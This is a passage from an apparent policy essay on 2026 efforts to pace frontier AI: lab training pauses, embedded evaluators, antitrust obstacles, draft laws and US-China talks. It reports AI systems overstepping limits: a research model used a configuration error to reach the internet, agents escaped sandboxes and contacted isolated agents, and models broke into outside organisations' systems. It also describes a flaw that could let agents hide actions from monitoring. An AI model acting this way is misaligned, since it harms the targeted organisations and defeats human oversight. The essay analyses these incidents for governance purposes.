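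Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*, told reporters that the company would meet higher safety standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development". EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Altman described the pause as keeping OpenAI's commitment to step in when its models' capabilities began to outpace its ability to make them safe, and that he called for common standards across the industry.

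#### The September pause and its end

OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October, after 11 days, and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. These flaws and mistakes let the agents escape their sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from.

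The pause helped protect many other companies. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use, and could have let attackers run their own code on those companies' systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version.

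The August pause seems to have been too short. OpenAI had spent two weeks strengthening the same research environments, yet in September a model got out and the agents then found more ways to do so. After the repairs, OpenAI reported only that it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a more difficult route may still exist.

On 22 October METR and Redwood Research disclosed several more weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

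Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have had a veto over the restart. Three days earlier, OpenAI had called for safety documentation before any such run continued, but it justified resuming by citing its attack tests, repairs, and improvements to monitoring and shutdown. In November, OpenAI described a procedure in which its Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This is better than leaving the decision to the managers of the training run, but because the review is optional, it is much weaker than requiring approval.

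OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. A rival that relied on OpenAI's public statements could have believed for those weeks that the pause was still in force. A pause is much less likely to encourage rivals to hold back if they cannot tell when it ends.

OpenAI cites its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of pacing. The decision protected customers from a model that had behaved worse than its predecessor in some tests. But holding back a finished model reduces a developer's sales without necessarily slowing its research, since it can apply what it learned to the next model.

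#### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic had already held back a model for longer than any of OpenAI's training pauses. According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company kept Mythos from general release between February and June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The newsletter also reports that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it in April, even though the company was withholding it from the public.

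Anthropic's summer halts were more like OpenAI's. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests. A month later it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

The delay announced on 30 November postpones pre-training, so it puts off the existence of a more capable model and not just its sale. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Anthropic has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar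 la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others, including leaders of capability work, are to follow.

Moving those people makes the delay more valuable than six idle weeks would be. But Amodei presents the voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could abandon them more easily than it abandoned its 2023 promise.

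Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check whether the delay is real, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. That is a fair criticism of a measure meant to influence rivals. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock-market prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement could have brought legal trouble, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. An embedded evaluator with access to the training schedule could verify the delay.

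### What the pauses cost

On 30 November OpenAI wrote that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", but it gave no figure. A figure is available for its safety monitoring, which needs about 20% more inference computing (the computing used to run models) for the activity it covers. If that activity made up half of a firm's total computing, the firm would need 10% more overall. Help Net Security also reports that the stricter security requirements caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research", but gives no amount.

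OpenAI's reported revenue rose during the same months. The Business Times put its annualised revenue at over $40 billion in mid-August, and Axios reported nearly $70 billion at the end of September, though that figure came from unnamed sources and is uncertain. Even if both figures are right, they do not show that the pauses had no downside.

Customers pay for models that already exist, so the work OpenAI put off in September would affect sales months later. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its two training pauses. Measuring how the pauses affected revenue would also require knowing what OpenAI would have earned without them, which nobody can observe.

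A firm can lose a lot of money by delaying a model even while its revenue grows. Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm has revenue of $60 billion a year and expects its next model to add 20%, or $12 billion a year. A six-week delay would cost it about $1.4 billion of that added revenue. If sales of its older models grow by more than that, its total revenue will still rise.

Anthropic's share price is no better a measure. The shares rose by about 7% on 30 November, and Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost. But the newsletter points out that a major stock index was adding the company that day, which forced index funds to buy. Investors could also have read about the delay in the prospectus a month earlier, so the rise was probably not a reaction to it.

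In that prospectus, Anthropic warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Companies list many risks that never materialise, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that either has happened.

Amodei's admission about Mythos is the best evidence of a loss, because it describes one that had already happened. But he has an interest in showing that Anthropic makes sacrifices, and "a significant chunk" is hard to check. thezvi writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term loss and sometimes does not, and that it is not always obvious when circumstances have left it no choice.

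Time lost now may also matter more than it did a year ago. If Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimated, a complete six-week halt would give up as much progress as an 11-week halt would have then. The real loss should be smaller because Anthropic has delayed only the start of one training run, not all its research. Still, six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, and Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race, according to Freedom Bunker.

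Both firms limited their losses by continuing to sell new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The delay in pre-training will affect unreleased products.

### Whether anyone else slowed down

There is little sign so far that these pauses slowed the rest of the industry. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. In August, the PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* already contrasted OpenAI's pause with Meta's conduct.

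Meta later held back a Muse model, but Zuckerberg mentioned this while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted work during the summer because their models had broken into other organisations. Firms with similar problems can pause at about the same time without responding to one another.

Amodei believes that firms do influence each other, for example through hiring. When people accept a job at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them. He writes in the second essay that after a few candidates do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. thezvi likes this approach but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false impression of how much recruits care.

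This kind of pressure probably works best for practices whose drawbacks are small compared with the talent they attract. A firm that copied Anthropic's delay would lose several weeks of progress on its next model, and could lose researchers who want to work on the most advanced systems. Amodei's example therefore does not show that competition for staff would lead other firms to slow down. Anthropic announced the November delay only on the last day of that month, so it is also too soon to know whether rivals will copy it.

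The delays are short compared with the time advocates of pacing want. Amodei's extra year would take almost nine six-week delays, and his extra two years about 17. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that even two extra years would not be enough. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slower development, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence.

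The longest delay in 2026 was to a release, when Anthropic withheld Mythos for four months. No leading developer has yet paused training for long enough to fall clearly behind, so the events of 2026 don't show whether a developer's managers, investors and staff would let a pause continue once it had fallen behind.

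## Rules that would bind rival firms

During the pauses of 2026, each firm decided for itself when to stop and resume. A common pace would require someone to check what every firm was doing and someone to act against any firm that broke the rules. By December 2026, the options ranged from examiners invited in by a firm to laws that could stop a firm from training a model.

### Embedded evaluators

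In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders lasting, employee-like access. The team would check whether the firm kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. He compared the team to supervisors that regulators sometimes station inside banks.

Unlike bank supervisors, who work for public authorities that can give a bank orders, embedded evaluators can only report what they find. Their reports can still be useful, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model firms keep to a slower pace more easily if their rivals would quickly notice cheating. Evaluators can help with this only if they have enough access to detect cheating and enough freedom to tell others about it.

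Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to quite different terms. *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (UA.News) describes METR's position at Anthropic, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Six researchers with employee-level access, who publish without needing approval |
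| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two reports, with redactions for confidentiality |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of the model and records from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
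| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inside of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is close to what Amodei proposed. Its researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can ask them to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. But a few categories can still cover a lot of information, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's November report showed.

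Altman had pledged to match Anthropic, but OpenAI gives its evaluators much less than employee-like access. They cannot read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, though checking this was a central purpose of Amodei's proposal.

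Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge. They may not be neutral, but the published terms support their claim. The work is still worthwhile because Apollo will examine whether training rewarded subversion and whether OpenAI could detect it, which outsiders can hardly determine from a finished model.

#### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

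Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the firms they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

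*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom factories chose and paid tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, auditors were more truthful when the researchers assigned them at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. AI developers could likewise pay into a fund that a public body would use to hire evaluators.

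The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also questions METR's independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, who is Amodei's sister. This is a looser tie than a contract, and METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence. Still, the result would be easier to trust if Anthropic had not chosen its own examiner.

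### A standards body for the industry

Evaluators also need common standards to judge firms against. Demis Hassabis, who stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in 2026, has been developing a joint government and industry body to set them.

Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official who oversaw its recommendation on AI ethics, objects that AI companies would have too much influence over how such a body is run, funded and organised. She argues that firms that profit from a product should not be the only ones to assess its risks and decide how much risk society accepts.

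Her objection is much stronger for writing tests than for deciding how much risk to accept. Developers know more than anyone else about how their models fail, so a body without them would probably write poor tests. But deciding whether a 1% risk of a serious attack is acceptable does not require knowing how to train a model. The body could let engineers design the tests and leave the acceptable level of risk to a public authority.

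Nadella endorsed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a few companies control such efforts. According to NDTV Profit, he wanted broad representation from different countries and fields, including academia. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this position because it sells customers a choice of models from different developers. Broader representation would make it harder for two or three firms to write rules that suit them, but it would also give reluctant firms more chances to delay a decision.

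Developers could ignore the body's published standards unless a law, a government buyer or an insurer required compliance. Ramos expects Amodei's version of such a body to hold back the release of models until they are safe. That would require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, but would not restrict training or internal use.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the promises, and neither training nor release depends on keeping them.

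The Accord covers xAI and Meta, whose absence could have undermined a narrower agreement, but Microsoft did not sign. The Accord's terms are loose enough that firms can meet them in very different ways. OpenAI presented its November agreements as meeting its commitments under the Accord, which thezvi finds plausible, but they fall short of Altman's pledge.

According to InfoCom, Amodei welcomed the Accord but argued that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. That is true if the company is careless and near the frontier, and the Accord gives the other signatories no remedy against it.

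### Why an agreement to slow down could be illegal

Firms could make their promises firmer by signing a contract with each other. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed an early scheme of this kind in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, summarises it as follows:

1. Testers examine frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails pauses further work on it.
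3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Developers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

This would make development itself depend on showing that a system is safe, at least after a failed test. It would also bind firms that had not failed a test, which is why it might break US competition law.

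#### How a court would look at it

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Suppose three leading developers agree to delay their next models by three months. A court would first ask whether there was an agreement, which there plainly was, though there would be none if a firm paused on its own. The court would then ask what kind of agreement it was. Lawyers call this kind a horizontal output restriction, because the firms compete with each other and have agreed to supply less for a time.

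For most agreements, the court would next weigh the benefits to competition against the harm, an approach known as the rule of reason. But courts treat a few kinds of agreement, including price-fixing and simple restrictions on output, as illegal *per se*, which means the firms cannot defend themselves by showing they had a good reason.

The wording and design of a pause would affect which approach a court took. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an October analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, contrasts an agreement to slow down together with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each firm sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally, but it would not stop anyone from racing.

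In one version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, though one firm's failed test would still reduce another firm's output. He points out that the features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties, would also prove an illegal agreement.

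#### What a safety defence would face

Even under the rule of reason, a safety defence might fail. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule against members bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

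AI developers could argue that their case is different because a failure could be catastrophic and most of the victims would have had no dealings with the firm. Felstead thinks a court might therefore be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed test. But a firm's lawyers have to consider the risk of losing, because successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If the delay cost customers $500 million, the firms could owe $1.5 billion. State attorneys general could also sue, even if the federal government did not.

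These antitrust concerns may already affect safety work unrelated to pauses. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly evaluated models, but only ones they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an argument in Lawfare that antitrust concerns may discourage firms from jointly evaluating unreleased models, when they could still fix problems before release.

#### What an exemption or official supervision could change

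AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) describes the exemption they want as broad, while *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* (PYMNTS) describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver for safety measures. This difference matters because an exemption that covered only sharing information about dangerous flaws would not protect a joint delay.

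Antitrust officials have mostly been sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that firms "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products.

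Kanter is right about many safety measures, since a firm can test its own model without asking its rivals. But his argument doesn't cover a firm that would slow down only if the others did, which is the case where an agreement is useful.

The Justice Department was considering new guidance in September. The guidance could be modeled on a 2014 statement in which the two federal agencies assured companies that they could usually share technical information about cyber threats. But guidance only describes how the agencies intend to use their discretion. Courts may find it persuasive, but customers and states could still sue. An exemption passed by Congress could stop those lawsuits too.

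Existing law offers little protection to rival firms that agree to do less research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures milder antitrust treatment, but Holland & Knight considers its protection only partial, and an agreement to limit research fits poorly under a law meant for joint research. Government supervision might offer more protection. In 1975 the Supreme Court let the New York Stock Exchange fix brokers' commissions because Congress had given the securities regulator authority over them. A standards body might receive similar protection if a regulator had to approve its rules, but Congress would first have to give a regulator that authority.

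A law requiring every frontier developer to stop at a given threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, because a firm that stops to obey the law is not conspiring with its rivals.

#### Whether a pause would become a cartel

A joint pause could also make money for the firms that joined it, because they could sell their existing models for longer with less fear that a rival would release a better one. The American Conservative predicts that Amodei's plans would create an "AI cartel". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it, and questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

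A limit that stops AI development above a certain capability would make the leading firm wait while weaker rivals catch up. But it would also bar anyone from overtaking the leader, and all the established firms could share the market more comfortably than if they were racing.

The details of an agreement would show whether it served safety or limited competition. Firms that wanted only safety would not need to discuss prices, customers or release plans with each other, because they could give that information to an outside auditor. Under a safety agreement, a pause would end when an independent tester reported a specified result, not when the firms judged that the market was ready, and newcomers could join on the same terms.

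Rules can also protect large firms by being expensive to follow. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a firm with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.1% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million spends half. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, partly addresses this by limiting mandatory testing to models above a threshold of computing power. A start-up would then face the cost only once it trained a very large model. It might still struggle to pay for the tests, so a public tester that charged in proportion to revenue would be fairer.

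The American Conservative also quotes Amodei as preferring regulation of all US frontier companies, because it would cover those unwilling to cooperate. Lawmakers would set the rule and the firms would have no power to change it, so this would not be a cartel in the usual sense. The danger would instead be that the firms had too much influence over the lawmakers.

### What the law requires and what it could require

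By early December, no law in the United States or the European Union required firms to prove that they could control a frontier model before training it. The main laws and proposals differ in what they would let a government stop.

| Measure | Status | Training and internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | No proof of control needed | No proof of control needed |
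| EU AI Act | Enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 | No approval needed | No prior approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Circulated in October 2026 | No approval needed | A judge can block it if a grave danger is imminent |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in 2026 | No reported condition | The government can halt deployment |
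| Amodei's outline | Published on 30 November 2026 | A regulator could block it | A regulator could block it |
| Casar and Sanders's bill | Proposed | Banned for superintelligent AI | Banned for superintelligent AI |

#### Illinois and the other states

Amodei groups SB 315 with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency laws, which Anthropic helped to pass. Such laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. The public may learn that a firm has weak safeguards, but the firm can keep training and selling its models.

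Firms can also comply with a disclosure rule without revealing how they make decisions. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate safety policy for its real decisions. This doesn't mean Anthropic misled anyone, but it is hard to learn much from such a disclosure. An evaluator inside the company could compare the framework with the policy.

#### The European Union

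The EU's AI Act requires firms that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself, and require a firm to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Firms that refuse can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

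These duties mainly concern models that firms put on the European market, though firms may have to start their risk work before then. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that attacked Hugging Face, so a model like it might fall outside these duties.

The Commission also depends on firms to tell it what has gone wrong. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, finds that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute suspects that firms report too little partly because the scope of their legal duty is unclear.

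#### Anthropic's three proposals

Anthropic has proposed three versions of a US law within six months. In June, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that qualified testers examine them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a model's release, but he did not ask for government power over its training.

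In October, Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft bill with a much higher bar for intervention. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, relaying Politico, reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. An evaluator who found such a danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

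That process could be too slow for an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted only about as long as the time allowed for the evaluator's report alone. The word "imminent" could also exclude serious risks. A model with a 1% chance of killing a million people would kill 10,000 on average, but a judge might not consider a 1% chance an imminent danger.

A good argument for involving a judge, however, is that a president who could stop any model without going to court might use that power against firms he disliked. The Trump administration had already barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts. In June, US export controls forced the company to suspend access to two of its models for almost three weeks, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The bill could deal with emergencies by letting officials suspend a model for a few days while a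 judge considered the case.

An Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft followed the framework the company had promoted since June, according to a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says the draft contradicts that position on one point, because it would override some state laws. In June Anthropic had said that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so the two positions conflict only if the draft is not a strong law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

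Amodei's outline of 30 November is considerably stricter. Firms would have to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of releasing them. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that crossed certain capability thresholds without safeguards to match. The outline also includes embedded evaluators and the waiting period of 60 to 90 days. States could still go further in most areas, and firms that followed the rules could still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

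Amodei's outline is the only one of the three proposals that comes close to the control condition, because a firm could lose the right to *develop* a model. But it describes a power to block models, while a strict control condition would require firms to get permission first, so the two differ when the regulator makes no decision. If ten models crossed a threshold and the regulator had staff to judge only six, the other four could go ahead under Amodei's outline but would have to wait under a strict control condition.

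Either system would also need skilled people to run it. Ramos points out that a Trump executive order asks firms to give the government access to models for up to 30 days before wider release, and that assessing them so quickly would take a lot of public-sector expertise. She wants governments to build an independent oversight institution, and to call any slowdown themselves so that nobody suspects a firm of arranging it for its own benefit. Licensed private testers could start sooner, but would need the safeguards on selection and pay that auditors need elsewhere. thezvi worries that firms could game even mandatory risk reports, and that tests may not constrain firms unless the law specifies what happens after a bad result.

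OpenAI also called for mandatory national rules in September. If Congress required the safety documentation that the company proposed for training runs, and let an outsider reject it, OpenAI would have to show that its training was safe rather than rely only on its leaders' judgement.

#### A ban on superintelligence

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wrote in response to Amodei's November essay that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

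A ban would need to define what it prohibits. If it covered every system that exceeded human abilities, a regulator would not have to decide whether a firm's safeguards were good enough, which would avoid some of the problems with Amodei's outline. But a developer could not get the ban lifted even by proving that people could control its model. If the ban covered only systems that people cannot control, as Casar's sentence suggests, someone would again have to judge the developer's evidence.

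## Slowing down across borders

A US law could slow every American developer at once, but it would not apply in China. A country that slowed down alone would be in much the same position as a firm that paused while its rivals carried on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, they expect the next developer to catch up in a couple of years. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

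Governments, unlike firms, can block a rival's access to chips, impose sanctions and spy. But no court can enforce a promise between two great powers, so a joint slowdown would probably last only as long as each could see that the other was keeping to it.

### Washington and Beijing

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's first essay, President Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep that lead, because "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation was needed but did not describe any, and he argued that winning would help with the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also wrote that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies and that China would gain most from an American slowdown (NDTV Profit, *'Traitors, Beware'*).

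Amodei and Trump both want the United States to stay ahead of China, but they disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Trump called the worries "a hoax" and said that robots would not take over the world. If he is right, slowing down would give up an advantage for nothing. But winning the race would not protect the United States from an AI system that its own developers could not control.

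Trump also asked when business leaders had called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". This contradicts David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, because the rules could hardly both ruin the leading firms and entrench them. Sacks added that a firm frightened by its own models should slow down without waiting for permission. This is a fair reply to a firm that uses its rivals as an excuse, but it wouldn't make those rivals slow down too.

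China's government objected to a different part of Amodei's essay. He had written that pacing the whole world would require China's cooperation. He had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

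The complaint serves Beijing's interests, but the difficulty is real. A country that is behind has little reason to join a slowdown if the other side is using the time to keep it behind. Guo did not reject limits on AI in principle. A top Chinese security official had also published an essay about the technology's risks, though he blamed "certain nations" for using their lead to hold others back.

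#### The dialogue

Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, met in Washington in late September. Afterwards both governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are nearly identical, except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, and the Chinese one to "AI". Neither announcement limits training or release.

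The next round was due in November. In remarks reported on 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were setting up the channel and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it was quoting a public speech. The two governments seem to agree that people should stay in control of AI, but they seem to have left the pace of development out of the talks.

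Even the incident channel needs preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that US-China relations now allow.

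A government can only pass on what it knows. OpenAI did not discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Washington could not have told Beijing anything useful during the attack, and Beijing might have mistaken the attack for a deliberate American operation. The channel would have helped afterwards, when Washington could have used it to explain quickly what had happened.

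### Britain's plan for a G20 compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a tipping point. He cited a letter from AISI, which believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them on the present course. AISI also said there was "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

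Britain will lead the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November that year. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four principles:

- People stay in control of AI systems and can identify problems and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents.
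- Independent experts assess how well companies manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public, for example in science and medicine.

The first principle is a version of the control condition, but it does not specify what happens to a developer that cannot meet it. None of the four principles specifies how fast AI development should proceed.

The compact's main attraction is that the G20 includes both the United States and China. Their membership is also its main difficulty, because the group works by consensus and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that AISI's American counterpart has a budget of about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's.

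Timing is another problem, because Amodei's warning about agents taking over the internet covered the period up to September 2027, two months before the summit. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long. AISI is due to propose technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and governments could adopt them without waiting for a compact.

### How much time a national lead provides

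Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight, meaning anyone could download them, so the estimate is also a rough measure of how far open-weight models lagged. An AISI report in December 2025 put the open-weight lag at four to eight months. Both estimates predate the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

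The lag of open-weight models is an imperfect measure of the American lead over China. Some open-weight models are American, and a Chinese developer may keep its best model private. The estimates also compare only published models. Anthropic held Mythos back for four months in 2026, so the best American models may be further ahead than estimated.

The Korea Times reports that in September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, a practice known as distillation. If part of China's progress comes from imitating American models, a US slowdown would slow China too. Developers can stay close behind a leader by imitating it, but they need their own research to overtake it.

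Suppose that none of this matters and China is simply seven months behind, moving as fast as the United States does at full speed. If American developers stopped, China would catch up in seven months. If they went at half speed, China would catch up in 14 months, but the Americans would have made seven months' worth of progress by then, so they would again have gained seven months. At any reduced speed, a country that slows down alone gains extra time equal to its lead before its rival catches up. Seven months is just over half of one extra year and less than a third of two.

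To get more time without an agreement, the leader would have to slow its rival too. If chip controls reduced China's pace to about 79% of full American speed, the United States could go at half speed for two years before China caught up, gaining one extra year. Gaining two extra years would require four years at half speed, with China held to about 65%. This helps explain why Amodei combines a slowdown at home with restrictions on chips. But the restrictions also make China less willing to cooperate, and if China did cooperate, the size of the lead would matter much less.

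### What inspectors could check

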